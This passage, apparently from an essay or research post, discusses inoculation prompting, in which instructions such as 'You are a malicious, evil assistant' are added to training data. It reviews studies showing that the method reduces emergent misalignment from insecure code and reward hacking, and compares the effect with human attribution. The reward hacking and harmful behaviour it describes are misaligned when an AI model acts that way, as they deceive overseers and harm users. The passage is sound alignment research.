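The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the model was much less likely to give harmful answers once the instruction was removed. It still learned the narrow behaviour, so the model trained on insecure code kept writing it.

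Wichers and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting in 2025. That year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related result for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in how its work is marked. When an instruction during training permitted the cheating, it led to less bad behaviour of other kinds.

This looks like the effect of an external justification. A child who left a toy alone because of a strong threat need not conclude that he dislikes it. Similarly, a model that cheated with permission need not cheat in other situations. The comparison with people goes beyond Tan and colleagues' explanation, which is about how training works. It fits the reward hacking study best, because there the model produced the behaviour itself and the instruction supplied a reason for it.

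This explanation fits Tan's own instructions less well. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" describes the model's character and gives it no outside reason to write bad code. In people, such a description should strengthen the belief that they are that sort of person, just as the foot-in-the-door effect tends to be larger when the requester tells people how helpful they are. If models inferred their character from training as people are supposed to infer theirs from behaviour, this instruction should have made the problem worse.

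### Explanations that need no self

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. In ordinary training on example text, the push on a model's score for the correct next token is proportional to

$$1 - p$$

where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after an English question, but 0.9 when the prompt also says to speak Spanish. (These numbers are invented too.) The push is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. With the instruction, the model can fit the example with little change to its weights, so less of the habit carries over to other prompts. The explanation works as well for Spanish as for malice, and it does not require the model to draw any conclusion about itself.

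A meaningless string of characters failed to prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code, as did an instruction that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the errors in the code. If the model simply learned to behave one way when an instruction was present and another way when it was absent, any distinctive text should have worked.

Another experiment supports the idea that the instruction has to call up the trait. Tan and colleagues taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned the associations.

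For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues also suggest that the model treats bad examples as signs of malign intent, and that the examples no longer suggest such intent when the instruction provides another reason for them. This is close to discounting in people, who infer less about character from behavior that has another explanation. The character can be anyone's, not just their own, as when a reader discounts a hostage's praise because it may have been coerced.

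The trait does not disappear completely. Models trained on insecure code with an inoculating instruction could still give harmful answers on other subjects when the prompt said "You write insecure code", although that sentence had not appeared in their training and does not ask for harm. Tan and colleagues find this hard to explain.
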